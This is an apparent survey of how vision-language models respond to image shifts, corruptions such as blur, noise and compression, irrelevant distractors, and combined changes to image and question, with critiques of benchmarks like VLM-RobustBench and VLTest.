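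Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, report that vision transformers, which cut an image into patches, are more sensitive to small shifts than standard convolutional networks. They redesigned a vision transformer to avoid aliasing, which made it respond consistently to shifts, even by a fraction of a pixel. It was more robust to shifts than other models of similar size, with little loss of accuracy. This is good evidence that aliasing contributes to the problem in image classifiers, but they did not test a VLM.

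The flips may also come from the way the image is divided into patches. If patches are 14 pixels wide, a four-pixel shift replaces four of the 14 columns in each patch with columns from its neighbour. A 14-pixel shift moves the contents of each patch intact into the next one, so only their positions change. If patch boundaries cause many of the flips, the number of flips should rise and fall as the shift grows, repeating every 14 pixels (measured after resizing). Padding also moves the picture relative to the patches, which would explain why it caused about as many flips as shifting did.

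In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) observed this kind of oscillation in DINOv2. They moved a 224-pixel crop around a 256-pixel image instead of wrapping the image, so each shift removed some scenery on one side and added some on the other. They used 1,000 photographs in which every crop contained the main object. For each crop, they used the encoder to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same kind of object.

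A shift of at most one pixel could change the most similar picture for 38% of photographs with DINOv2 and 43% with OpenCLIP. The predicted label changed less often, for 7% and 15% respectively. A VLM's language model receives the encoder's detailed output, not a label, so it may be exposed to changes that a classifier would hide. Shifman and Weiss also tested a network built to be unaffected by wrap-around shifts. A realistic one-pixel shift could still change its most similar picture about 10% of the time, so passing a wrap-around test doesn't guarantee that a model can handle real camera movement.

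They attribute the oscillations to the patches but did not vary the patch size to check. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (Ercan, 2026) tested the idea more directly by moving the patch grid to four positions and averaging the results. This improved scores for labelling the parts of an image by 0.8 to 1.4 points. The gain is small, but so was the drop in accuracy that Wani and colleagues measured under shifts, and many individual answers can change even when average accuracy barely does.

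Two experiments have tested how patch boundaries affect VLMs. In *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), Zhang, Hu and colleagues moved a short number across a plain white image in small steps and asked five open VLMs to read it. When the number moved sideways, four of the five models did worse when it lay entirely inside one patch than when a boundary cut through it, the opposite of what one would expect. Even Qwen-VL-Chat, which read the numbers almost perfectly, varied by about ten points. When the number moved up and down, only LLaVA-1.5 clearly did better at the boundaries. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a small object is easier to recognise when it is spread over more patches, unless those patches are far apart in the language model's input sequence.

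Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) found in *Steal the Patch Size* that open and commercial VLMs, including GPT and Claude models, counted the cells of a coloured grid less accurately when the lines between cells fell exactly on patch boundaries.

Together, these experiments show that the position of the patch grid can change a VLM's answer. Both used artificial images designed to make the effect visible, so we can't tell from them how many flips on ordinary photographs have this cause. Rosenfeld and colleagues could have provided a clue by reporting flips separately for each size of shift, but they combined all eight.

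The researchers also compared the network's internal activations for variants that changed the answer and variants that did not. Those that changed the answer altered the activations more at every layer. For image changes, the difference between the two groups shrank in the last layers, which surprised the researchers because the model produces its final answer there. The comparison doesn't identify which step in processing the image started the change.

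Shifman and Weiss also propose a remedy that doesn't require knowing the cause. A program scores every crop of the image using a fixed formula and passes only the highest-scoring one to the encoder. After a small shift, the same crop usually still scores highest, so the encoder receives identical pixels. With DINOv2, a one-pixel shift could change the most similar picture for 38% of photographs without the remedy and about 5% with it, while classification accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%. They did not test the remedy on a VLM, and it would probably suit VQA less well, because the 140-pixel-wide crops left out about 60% of each 224-pixel image, which might include whatever the question was about.

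## How do models respond to blurred, noisy and compressed images?

Unlike shifting or cropping, blur, noise and compression degrade a photograph's quality. These changes, which researchers call corruptions, are common in everyday pictures, and a blind person who uses a VQA model through a phone may have no way to check whether a photograph is sharp.

### How testers make corruptions

Most tests follow ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich built in 2019 for image classifiers. In ImageNet-C, a short program produces each type of corruption, with settings for five severity levels, from 1 (weakest) to 5.

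Shot noise, for example, imitates the grain of a picture taken in dim light, when each point on the camera's sensor catches few photons. Let $r$ be a pixel's brightness from 0 to 1, and $c$ the average number of photons that a white pixel would catch. A common version of the program draws a random photon count and replaces the brightness with

$$r' = \frac{N}{c},\qquad N\sim\text{Poisson}(c\,r)$$

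At $c=60$, a mid-grey pixel receives 30 photons on average, and the count typically varies by about five. At $c=3$, it receives 1.5 on average, and 22% of the time it receives none and turns black.

Other corruptions are simpler. Gaussian noise adds a random number to every pixel, while impulse noise turns some pixels black or white. Defocus blur spreads each pixel over a disc. Pixelation shrinks the picture and enlarges it again.

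Severity labels aren't comparable across studies. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses five levels in the style of ImageNet-C, while *VLM-RobustBench* uses three levels of its own.

| Corruption | What the setting controls | Xu and colleagues, levels 1 to 5 | VLM-RobustBench, low / mid / high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation of the noise | 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 | 0.02 / 0.06 / 0.10 |
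| Shot noise | Photon scale (lower is noisier) | 60, 25, 12, 5, 3 | 25 / 10 / 5 |
| Impulse noise | Share of pixels replaced | 3%, 6%, 9%, 17%, 27% | 1% / 4% / 8% |
| Defocus blur | Radius of the disc in pixels | 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 1 / 3 / 5 |
| Pixelation | Size to which the picture shrinks | 60%, 50%, 40%, 30%, 25% | 90% / 50% / 20% |

"High" Gaussian noise in VLM-RobustBench is weaker than level 2 in the other study. The effect of a blur also depends on the size of the image. A blur disc with a radius of five pixels would ruin a thumbnail but might go unnoticed in a photograph 4,000 pixels wide.

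### What makes a corruption realistic?

*Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (Ishmam, Tashdeed and colleagues, 2024) gives everyday causes for the corruptions it tests. Gaussian noise appears in low light, defocus blur when the subject is out of focus, and zoom blur when the camera moves rapidly towards an object. JPEG compression discards detail to make the file smaller. All four can occur in phone photographs. Speckle noise is more typical of medical and radar images.

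Real photographs usually have several of these faults at once. A picture taken in a dark room may be dim, blurred by a shaky hand, grainy and compressed. The lens and movement blur the image before the sensor adds noise, and the phone's software then smooths the noise and compresses the file. A realistic simulation would apply these effects in the same order. The benchmarks in this section apply one corruption at a time to a finished picture, so the noise in their images is often less smoothed than in any photo a phone would save.

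Ishmam and colleagues define robustness as expected accuracy when corruptions occur as often as they do in real life, but their scores weight all 14 corruptions and all five severity levels equally. The averages therefore don't estimate how often a phone user would get a wrong answer.

### The Visual Robustness Benchmark

Ishmam and colleagues took 3,000 images and about 16,000 questions from VQA v2. They applied 14 corruptions to each image, each at five levels, which produced 210,000 corrupted images. They then tested six models. Three of them, ViLT, BLIP and VLE, are fairly small models trained for VQA, and two are versions of LLaVA-1.5. The sixth, PNP, combines a captioning model with a text-only question answerer and has no VQA training.

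The Visual Robustness Error (VRE) combines five measures. Let $E_0$ be a model's error on clean images and $E_1$ to $E_5$ its errors at the five perturbation levels, where error is one minus the standard VQA score. ViLT's error is 0.287 on clean images and 0.326, 0.374, 0.460, 0.526 and 0.569 at the five levels of shot noise.

| Measure | How to calculate it | ViLT under shot noise |
|---|---|---|
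| First drop | $(E_1-E_0)/E_0$ | 0.14 |
| Range of error | (largest error − smallest) / smallest | 0.98 |
| Error rate | Slope of the best straight line through the errors | 0.06 |
| Average error | Mean of the errors | 0.42 |
| Average difference | Mean of $E_l-E_0$ over levels 1 to 5 | 0.16 |

These numbers have different ranges, so each measure $M$ is rescaled with the smallest and largest values found for any model and corruption:

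$$M_{\text{scaled}}=\frac{M-M_{\min}}{M_{\max}-M_{\min}}$$

The VRE is the weighted average of the five scaled measures. By default each has a weight of 0.2, but a user who expects only mild corruption could give the first drop more weight. A lower VRE means a more robust model.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Average points lost | VRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 71.3% | 6.6 | 0.230 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78.3% | 7.8 | 0.258 |
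| BLIP | 78.2% | 8.7 | 0.286 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 79.8% | 8.7 | 0.290 |
| VLE | 77.1% | 9.4 | 0.316 |
| PNP | 64.8% | 24.3 | 0.712 |

ViLT has the best VRE, although LLaVA-1.5-13B was more accurate on corrupted images (72.5% against 65.7%, with clean images included in both averages). Part of ViLT's advantage comes from two of the measures, which penalise accurate models by dividing by the smallest or the clean error. A five-point rise in error is 17% of ViLT's clean error but 25% of LLaVA-1.5-13B's. ViLT also lost the fewest points, so the formulas don't explain the whole ranking. When Ishmam and colleagues gave average error a weight of 0.6, LLaVA-1.5-13B came first.

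The PNP result looks wrong. Its error jumped from 0.352 on clean images to at least 0.570 at the lightest level of every corruption, including JPEG compression, which barely affected the other models. At higher levels it rose slowly. A difference in setup between the clean and corrupted runs would explain this pattern better than sensitivity to corruption. PNP's large initial increases in error also affect the other models' VRE scores, because they stretch the scale used to score every model.

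The results for a single model are easier to interpret. These are the points that LLaVA-1.5-13B lost.

| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 8.9 | 33.9 |
| Zoom blur | 9.8 | 24.7 |
| Lower contrast | 1.0 | 18.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 3.9 | 17.4 |
| Defocus blur | 6.9 | 17.0 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 5.6 |
| Brightness | 0.1 | 4.7 |

The mildest defocus blur raised the model's error more than the strongest JPEG compression did. But within each of the 14 corruptions, error rose at every step from clean images to level 5.

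### VLM-RobustBench

*VLM-RobustBench* covers 11 newer open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Nine answered directly, and the other two, both "Thinking" versions of Qwen3-VL, wrote out their reasoning first.

The researchers used a fifth of the questions from each of two multiple-choice benchmarks. MMBench (869 questions) mostly tests what a model can see. MMMU-Pro (532 questions) covers 30 academic subjects, with ten options per question, and depends less on the picture. Removing the image lowered accuracy, averaged over the nine direct models, by 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 points on MMMU-Pro. The researchers call the accuracy lost without the image the visual gain. They divide the drop caused by each corruption by the visual gain to get the relative corruption error, which is 100% when a corrupted picture is no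 more useful than no picture.

The 42 graded corruptions include blur, noise, weather, compression, geometric distortion, covered areas, colour changes and overlaid text. The seven ungraded changes include mirror flips and colour inversion. The table gives the average drop on MMBench for some conditions.

| Change | Average drop on MMBench, in points |
|---|---|
| Upsampling by a factor of 6 | 31 |
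| Elastic distortion, high | 25 |
| Upsampling by a factor of 3 | 16 |
| Zoom blur, high | 12 |
| Vertical flip | 10.3 |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 |
| Glass blur, low | 8.1 |
| Horizontal flip | 6.9 |
| Greyscale | 3.2 |
| Brightness cut to a tenth | 1.6 |

Heavy JPEG compression (quality 20) lowered accuracy by an average of 0.3 points for the Qwen3-VL models and 0.6 for the InternVL3.5 models. The effect of noise varied widely by model family. The strongest shot noise lowered accuracy by 12.9 points for Gemma 3 and 12.4 for InternVL3.5, but only 5.1 for Qwen3-VL and 5.6 for Molmo2.

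On MMMU-Pro the drops were smaller, and strong zoom blur caused the largest drop relative to the visual gain, with a relative corruption error of 78%.

The researchers conclude that VLMs are "semantically strong but spatially fragile". They suggest that distortion disturbs the contents of the encoder's patches, while brightness changes and compression leave the layout intact. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The largest drop, 31 points, came from upsampling, which means enlarging the picture. This is surprising because enlargement alone keeps everything in view, and most models resize large pictures anyway. The researchers blame interpolation artefacts, the small errors that arise when software fills in new pixels. The program may instead have cropped the enlarged picture back to its original size. At a factor of six, that would leave only 1/36 of the scene, and the models would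 have failed because the evidence was gone. The published settings give only the enlargement factor, so they don't show whether the picture was cropped.

Several other changes can alter the correct answer. VLM-RobustBench marks every answer against the original key, even when the picture is upside down or has inverted colours. If a red car turns cyan, a model that answers "cyan" is marked wrong. Ishmam and colleagues raise this problem for greyscale images, which are not among their 14 corruptions. In VLM-RobustBench, inverting the colours lowered scores by 10.1 points on MMBench but by 1.4 on MMMU-Pro, where fewer questions probably ask about colour. The MMBench category with the largest average drop, 5.3 points, was image style, which a corruption may itself change. VLM-RobustBench has no human comparison, so it is unknown how much of these drops people would also show.

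### Does severity predict damage?

On average, MMBench scores fell more as the corruption became more severe. The mean drop was 0.7 points at low severity, 1.9 at mid and 4.6 at high. A drop of more than ten points occurred in 2 of the 378 combinations of model and corruption at low severity, 9 at mid and 38 at high.

Severity labels are a poor guide to how much damage different types of corruption do. Low glass blur did about five times as much damage as the strongest darkening, although the dark picture looks much worse to a person. With glass blur, the Qwen3-VL models even lost less as severity increased, dropping 7.0 points at low severity, 5.6 at mid and 4.1 at high.

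The way the program makes glass blur may explain this. Glass blur usually shuffles neighbouring pixels and then smooths the result, and the published settings raise only the smoothing from one level to the next. If the shuffling stayed the same, stronger smoothing would hide some of the scrambled pixels, which may make the "high" version easier to read than the "low" one.

The researchers also checked whether damage increased with severity for each model and corruption. The order was wrong in 30.2% of cases on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro, and the correlation between severity and damage was 0.71 on MMBench and 0.34 on MMMU-Pro. They argue that chance can't explain these violations, because every run used the same corrupted images. Fixed images make a result repeatable, but a different sample of questions could still change the order. If a corruption had no effect, the three severity levels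 would fall in the expected order only one time in six, ignoring ties. Most drops on MMMU-Pro were tiny, and one question is worth 0.2 points there, so many of the violations are probably noise. In Ishmam and colleagues' test, which used about 16,000 questions, LLaVA-1.5-13B's errors showed no violations.

### Are larger models more robust?

*VLM-RobustBench* has three families with more than one size. The average drops below follow from its published relative corruption errors and visual gains.

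| Model | MMBench, clean | Average drop | MMMU-Pro, clean | Average drop | Visual gain on MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4% | 1.9 | 31.5% | −0.5 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2% | 2.5 | 35.2% | 0.5 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 1.7 | 40.7% | 2.1 | 17.0 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3% | 3.5 | 37.3% | 1.4 | 12.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1% | 3.3 | 41.0% | 2.3 | 14.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6% | 2.7 | 42.0% | 0.8 | 15.1 |
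| Molmo2-4B | 88.5% | 2.4 | 31.8% | 0.6 | 12.0 |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 2.1 | 31.2% | 0.1 | 7.4 |

On MMBench, the largest model in each family lost slightly less than the smallest, but the differences are under a point, too small to mean much with 869 questions. On MMMU-Pro, the larger Qwen3-VL models lost more. The 4B model did slightly better on corrupted images than on clean ones, which isn't a sign of good vision, because having the image had raised its score by only 7.1 points and it had little to lose. The 30B model gained 17 points from having the image and lost some of them when the image was corrupted.

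In Ishmam and colleagues' study, the 13B version of LLaVA was 1.5 points more accurate than the 7B version on clean images, but both scored about 46% under the strongest shot noise. Wani and colleagues likewise found that size improved accuracy but not stability when they shifted images or added overlays to them.

Developers also compress models, for instance through quantisation, which can store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) compared a 4-bit Qwen2.5-VL-7B with SmolVLM2-500M, a 16-bit model with about a fifteenth as many parameters. On 2,000 VQA v2 questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 55.6% and SmolVLM2-500M scored 47.8%. When Erol blurred 100 images whose questions both models had answered correctly, each model lost three points.

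That is three answers out of 100, so the true loss for either model could be from about 0.6% to 8.5%. The sample also leaves out the questions that the small model had already got wrong, where blur might have hurt it most. Since the models differ in size, precision and design, the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of these. Erol ran two further tests to separate them, but the samples were so small that the results are only hints. Quantisation appeared to add three points of blur sensitivity to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the 3B version appeared more sensitive than the 7B version at the same precision.

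Erol found a clearer difference between the two models after changing the questions. A blur test alone would have made them look equally reliable. When a follow-up question negated something the models had originally answered correctly, accuracy fell by 33.2 points for SmolVLM2-500M and 20.8 for the 4-bit Qwen model. When asked whether a visible object was absent, SmolVLM2-500M answered "yes" in every trial on one of the two datasets, while Qwen did so in 14%. The small model's answers may simply have matched whatever the question suggested.

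### Does reasoning before answering help?

A model can reason in text before it answers, either because the prompt includes an instruction to think step by step or because its developers trained it to. *VLM-RobustBench* compares both kinds of reasoning with direct answers.

| Model and mode | MMBench, clean | Average drop | MMMU-Pro, clean | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, direct | 88.4% | 1.9 | 31.5% | −0.5 |
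| Qwen3-VL-4B, step-by-step prompt | 86.9% | 2.5 | 32.1% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 89.3% | 1.8 | 43.5% | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, direct | 90.2% | 2.5 | 35.2% | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, step-by-step prompt | 89.6% | 3.2 | 42.0% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 91.1% | 3.0 | 50.0% | 3.8 |

Reasoning made little difference to the drop in accuracy on MMBench. On MMMU-Pro, the Thinking models lost more but stayed well ahead on average. Their lead could nearly vanish under the worst corruption, because reasoning can't replace information missing from the image. Upsampling by a factor of six took Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking from 50.0% to 26.9% and the direct model from 35.2% to 26.3%.

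The Thinking models used sampling, so their clean scores depend partly on chance. A clean score that was high by chance would make all 133 drops look larger.

In a larger comparison, *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning training had little effect on robustness to corruption. They paired Qwen2.5-VL-7B with five reasoning models built from it, and Qwen3-VL-8B with its Thinking version. Each model answered 14,956 questions from eight benchmarks under 20 corruptions, one of which removes the image. On the six general benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 84.5% of its clean accuracy and its reasoning versions kept 81.6% to 84.9%. On the two mathematical benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 89.9% and the reasoning versions kept 86.6% to 91.6%. When both models in a pair had answered a question correctly before corruption,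 corruption had the same effect on both in 91.1% of cases.

Sun and colleagues then kept the images clear and used an image generator to add a true but irrelevant detail to each one. People checked that the correct answers stayed the same. The resulting benchmark, Distract-Bench, contains 506 images, mostly from mathematical and academic questions.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with distractor | Drop |
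|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0% | 73.7% | 6.3 |
| Five reasoning versions of it | 71.9% to 83.4% | 61.3% to 75.3% | 8.1 to 12.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 84.8% | 83.6% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 85.0% | 81.0% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 69.2% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 78.1% | 3.6 |

All six reasoning models lost more accuracy than the models they came from. The Qwen3-VL gap is only about 14 questions, but chance is a less likely explanation because all six differences are in the same direction. Wrong answers also mentioned the distractor more often than right ones. GPT-5, for example, mentioned it in 53.4% of its wrong answers and 9.1% of its right ones. This fits Sun and colleagues' view that models treat the irrelevant detail as evidence and reason from it, although a mention doesn't prove that the detail caused the mistake.

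In visual chain-of-thought (visual CoT), a model first draws a box around the region of the picture that seems relevant, then answers from the whole picture and an enlarged view of that region. Xu and colleagues ran LLaVA-1.5-7B and VisCoT-7B with and without this step on four datasets, covering birds, receipts, documents and text in photographs. They used eight corruptions and four white-box attacks, which gives 96 comparisons.

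Visual CoT had the larger relative drop in accuracy in 70 of the 96 cases, and its average drop was 26.3%, compared with 18.6% without it. It was still more accurate under perturbation in 79 cases. These averages mix ordinary corruptions with white-box attacks, and some of the published drops don't match the published accuracies. When recalculated from the accuracies for the eight corruptions alone, the average relative drops are about 17% with visual CoT and 11% without it. Average accuracy fell from 49.6% to 41.7% with visual CoT and from 33.9% to 32.3% without it.

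The extra step therefore helped overall, but corruption removed much of the benefit. On the document questions, however, visual CoT had the smaller relative drop for both models. The samples also seem small. Every accuracy on the bird dataset is an even percentage, as it would be with 50 questions, and the models without visual CoT mostly scored higher on that dataset when noise or blur was added.

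Xu and colleagues attribute the extra sensitivity to corruption to the model's choice of image region, since answers were worst affected when corruption made it choose the wrong one. Adding regions from Grounding DINO, a separate model that finds objects matching a text description, raised accuracy by about 6% on average.

### How recent is the evidence?

The newest models tested on corrupted images are open models of the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Molmo2 generation, with at most 30 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5, the only closed models in these studies, on distractors but not on corruptions. None of the studies includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon.

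*Seeing vs. Counting* tested gemini-3.8-flash on diagrams with elastic distortions of only three and six pixels, so it offers weak evidence about later models.

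## What is missed when image and question are tested separately?

Someone who takes a blurred photograph may also mistype the question about it. A model may answer correctly with either the blur or the typing error alone, but incorrectly with both. Tests that change only the image or only the question can't find this joint failure.

Using VLTest, Duan and colleagues found an error that appeared only when the image and question were both changed. The picture showed brown donuts, and the question was "What color are the donuts?" One edit altered the shading of the donuts, and another reworded the question as "Which color do these donuts have?" The model still answered "brown" after either edit alone, but answered "yellow" when the two were combined.

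A tester needs four matched inputs to identify a joint failure. The table shows how to read the results if all four have the same correct answer.

| Original | Image changed | Question changed | Both changed | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | Joint failure |
| ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | The image change is enough to cause an error |
| ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | The question change is enough to cause an error |
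| ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | The question change undoes the error |
| ✗ | any | any | any | The model got the question wrong to begin with |

A tester who runs only the original input and the one with both changes can't tell the first three rows apart. Xu and colleagues designed MetaRA to run only these two inputs because they considered single changes covered by earlier studies. Duan and colleagues ran some of MetaRA's relations with the single-change inputs added. In 31% of the joint tests, at least one of the two changes alone produced an unaccepted answer, so a wrong answer in those tests is not evidence that the combination matters.

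Average scores can't replace the matched inputs either. *M3-Test* illustrates this with four questions that a model answers correctly in their original form. Suppose two models have identical results on the single changes but differ when both changes occur together:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image changed, both models | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 50% |
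| Question changed, both models | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | 50% |
| Both changed, model A | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | 50% |
| Both changed, model B | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 50% |

Every accuracy is 50%, but only model B has a joint failure, on question 1.

### How VLTest makes and checks its variants

VLTest works in six steps:

1. **Change the image.** A network called a VQGAN compresses the picture into a 32 × 32 grid of codes, each from a list of 8,192, and can rebuild the picture from the grid. The program takes the 15 most common codes in the picture, replaces each of them with another code wherever it occurs, and rebuilds the picture. Similar codes give mild changes, and dissimilar codes give strong ones.
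2. **Change the question.** One language model writes five rewordings. A second replaces up to five words in each with others that fit the context, and a third ranks the results by similarity to the original.
3. **Filter.** The program keeps a question only if a language model trained to detect implication finds that the original and the variant imply each other. It keeps an image only if an image encoder rates it as very similar to the original.
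4. **Test single changes.** The program tests up to 500 changed images with the original question and up to 500 changed questions with the original image.
5. **Test combinations.** It runs up to 1,000 pairs of the same changes, starting with pairs in which the model gave an accepted answer to each change alone.
6. **Judge.** A separate VLM, Llama 4 Maverick, checks every apparent failure.

Compressing and rebuilding a picture alters small details even if no code changes, and this alone changed the models' answers on 4% to 9% of the test inputs. All four matched inputs therefore use rebuilt pictures, so that the "original" has the same artefacts as the variants.

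Filtering raised the share of changed questions that kept the original correct answer from 78.8% to 93.1%, and the share of changed images that did so from 86.5% to 95.4%. But when a change alters the correct answer, a model that gives the new correct answer appears to have failed, so the remaining faulty variants are concentrated among the apparent failures.

The judge makes two checks, with the original input and its accepted answers for reference. It first decides whether the variant still has the same correct answer, without seeing the model's answer, so that a plausible wrong answer can't influence its view of what is correct. It then sees the model's answer and decides whether it is wrong. The judge confirms a joint failure only if it finds that the correct answer is the same for all the variants, and that the model is right when the question or the image is changed alone but wrong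 when both are changed.

In the main experiment, Duan and colleagues tested six fine-tuned models, two on each of three tasks: VQA, matching captions to pictures, and deciding whether a statement about two pictures is true. The experiment produced 148,314 apparent failures, of which 81.7% were confirmed, as noted earlier. In another 14.8%, the correct answer had changed. The rest were invalid inputs, cases the judge could not decide, and correct answers that were worded differently.

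The judge confirmed 86% to 92% of the apparent failures for image changes, 77% to 87% for question changes and 75% to 83% for combinations. Combinations did worst partly because two changes that each preserve the answer can alter it together. Suppose the question is about a man in a red jacket. Shifting the jacket's colour slightly towards orange may leave it recognisably red, and replacing "red" with "crimson" in the question may still fit the original image. But "crimson" would not describe the orange-tinted jacket. In 8.3% of the apparent joint failures, the combination changed the correct answer although neither change did so alone. A tester therefore has to check the combined input as well as its parts.

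Nine graduate students who were not authors of the study reviewed the sampled failures, and their labels supported 88.8% to 94.6% of them. Two students labeled each case, and a third settled disagreements. The 94.6% figure, for joint failures in VQA, comes from fewer than 40 cases and has a 95% confidence interval of 82% to 99%. The judge's mistakes included missing changes to the correct answer and marking correct answers as wrong because of their wording.

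Of the apparent joint failures, 77.5% passed every check. Rechecking the single changes removed only 2.8%. This low figure doesn't mean that the single-change inputs are unnecessary, because VLTest had already used their results to choose which pairs to run.

The VQA results include two general-purpose open models and two commercial ones. The last column gives the share of unchanged inputs on which the model's answer varied between repeated calls.

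| Model | Starting inputs | Joint tests per input | Joint failures per 1,000 joint tests | Answer varied on repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma (fine-tuned) | 100 | 1,000 | 197 | – |
| BEiT-3 (fine-tuned) | 100 | 1,000 | 173 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100 | 1,000 | 250 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 100 | 1,000 | 176 | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 45 | 50 | 173 | 4.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44 | 50 | 194 | 2.3% |

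Random variation is unlikely to explain most of the commercial models' joint failures, because the three-out-of-five rule for repeat calls applied to them too. The small number of starting inputs is a bigger problem. The rates imply roughly 400 joint failures for each model, but these come from about 45 pictures. A few unusually fragile pictures could shift the rate considerably, so the data aren't enough to rank GPT-4o mini against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

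Qwen3-VL-32B had 29% fewer joint failures than the 8B version on VQA, and about 20% and 25% fewer on the other two tasks. That is some evidence that size helps, although each model started from its own set of correctly answered inputs.

### Do the two changes interact?

A joint failure can arise in two ways. In what Duan and colleagues call an additive failure, each change pushes the model part of the way towards the wrong answer, and the two together are enough to produce it. In what they call an interaction failure, the combined effect is greater than the sum of the separate effects. For instance, a reworded question might make the model rely on the part of the picture that the edit altered.

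They distinguish the two with the models' output scores, which VLTest doesn't otherwise need. Let $\hat{y}$ be the wrong answer that the model gives when both image and question change, and $A_0$ the set of accepted answers. For any of the four inputs $s$, the margin is

$$\eta(s)=\max_{y\in A_0}\log p(y\mid s)-\log p(\hat{y}\mid s)$$

A positive margin means the model gives an accepted answer a higher probability than $\hat{y}$. At a margin of 2.0, for example, "brown" is $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, times as probable as "yellow".

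Write $\eta_0$ for the margin on the original, $\eta_I$ with the image changed, $\eta_Q$ with the question changed and $\eta_{IQ}$ with both changed. The image change alone shifts the margin by $\eta_I-\eta_0$, and the question change alone shifts it by $\eta_Q-\eta_0$. If the effects simply add up, the margin with both changes should be

$$\tilde{\eta}=\eta_0+(\eta_I-\eta_0)+(\eta_Q-\eta_0)=\eta_I+\eta_Q-\eta_0$$

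Here are two invented joint failures:

| | Original | Image changed | Question changed | Predicted, both changed | Measured, both changed | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 + 0.9 − 2.0 = −0.3 | −0.1 | Additive |
| Case 2 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 + 1.2 − 2.0 = 0.6 | −0.2 | Interaction |

In case 1, the image change lowers the margin by 1.2 and the question change lowers it by 1.1. The model still answers correctly after either change alone, but together they exceed the initial margin of 2.0. In case 2, the separate effects add up to only 1.4, so the model should still answer correctly after both changes, but it fails.

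Of the 84,768 joint failures with usable scores, 16.5% were interaction failures. The share was 13.8% for PaliGemma and 15.1% for BEiT-3 on VQA, and reached 22.6% on the task with two pictures. For every model, the combined damage in the median joint failure was slightly less than the sum of the separate effects, as in case 1.

The split, including the 16.5%, depends on measuring effects in log-probabilities, which is a reasonable choice but not the only one. Suppose "brown" and "yellow" are the only possible answers in case 1. The margins then correspond to probabilities for "brown" of 88% on the original, 69% with the image changed and 71% with the question changed. Adding the effects in percentage points instead predicts 69 + 71 − 88 = 52%, so "brown" should still win, and the same failure would count as an interaction.

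Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, had earlier applied a related additive calculation to whole datasets. They call a model additive if its score for each answer is the sum of one part that depends only on the text and another that depends only on the image:

$$f(t,v)=f_T(t)+f_V(v)$$

Such a model would be poor at VQA. If a picture shows brown donuts on a blue plate, the amount the image adds to each answer's score, "brown" or "blue", would be the same whether the question was about the donuts or the plate.

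Hessel and Lee measured how much LXMERT, a VQA model from 2019, depended on combining question and image. They took 500 questions with their images, ran the model on all 250,000 possible pairings, and used the averages to calculate the closest additive version of its scores, in which one term depends only on the question and the other only on the image. They repeated this on 15 random samples. Accuracy fell from 70.3% with the original scores to 40.5% with the additive ones, while always giving the most common answer scored 23.4%.

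LXMERT therefore relied heavily on interactions between image and question, while most of the joint failures in VLTest look additive. These results are compatible because the LXMERT result comes from pairing a question with entirely different images, whereas the VLTest failures come from modest changes to one image and one question. For any smooth function, the effects of small changes approximately add up, even if the function as a whole is far from additive.

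The distinction matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the model gives wrong answers, since single-change tests miss both kinds of failure. It matters more to someone trying to fix the model, because if most joint failures are additive, making the model more robust to blur and to rewording separately should prevent many of them.

### What passing every single-change test leaves open

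*M3-Test* measures how many questions a model answers correctly under every separate change to the image or the question but gets wrong under some combination of the two. The researchers took 500 questions from each of three VQA datasets and applied five kinds of change to the image and five to the question, each at four strengths.

| Image change | Weakest to strongest | Question change | Example |
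|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | Radius of 1 to 6 pixels | Typing errors | "frisbee" → "frrisbee" |
| Noise | Standard deviation of 5 to 30, on a scale of 255 | Neighbouring keys | "frisbee" → "fridbee" |
| JPEG compression | Quality 70 to 10 | Character-recognition errors | "official" → "offlclal" |
| Brightness | 15% to 60% up or down | Spacing and punctuation | Double spaces, no question mark |
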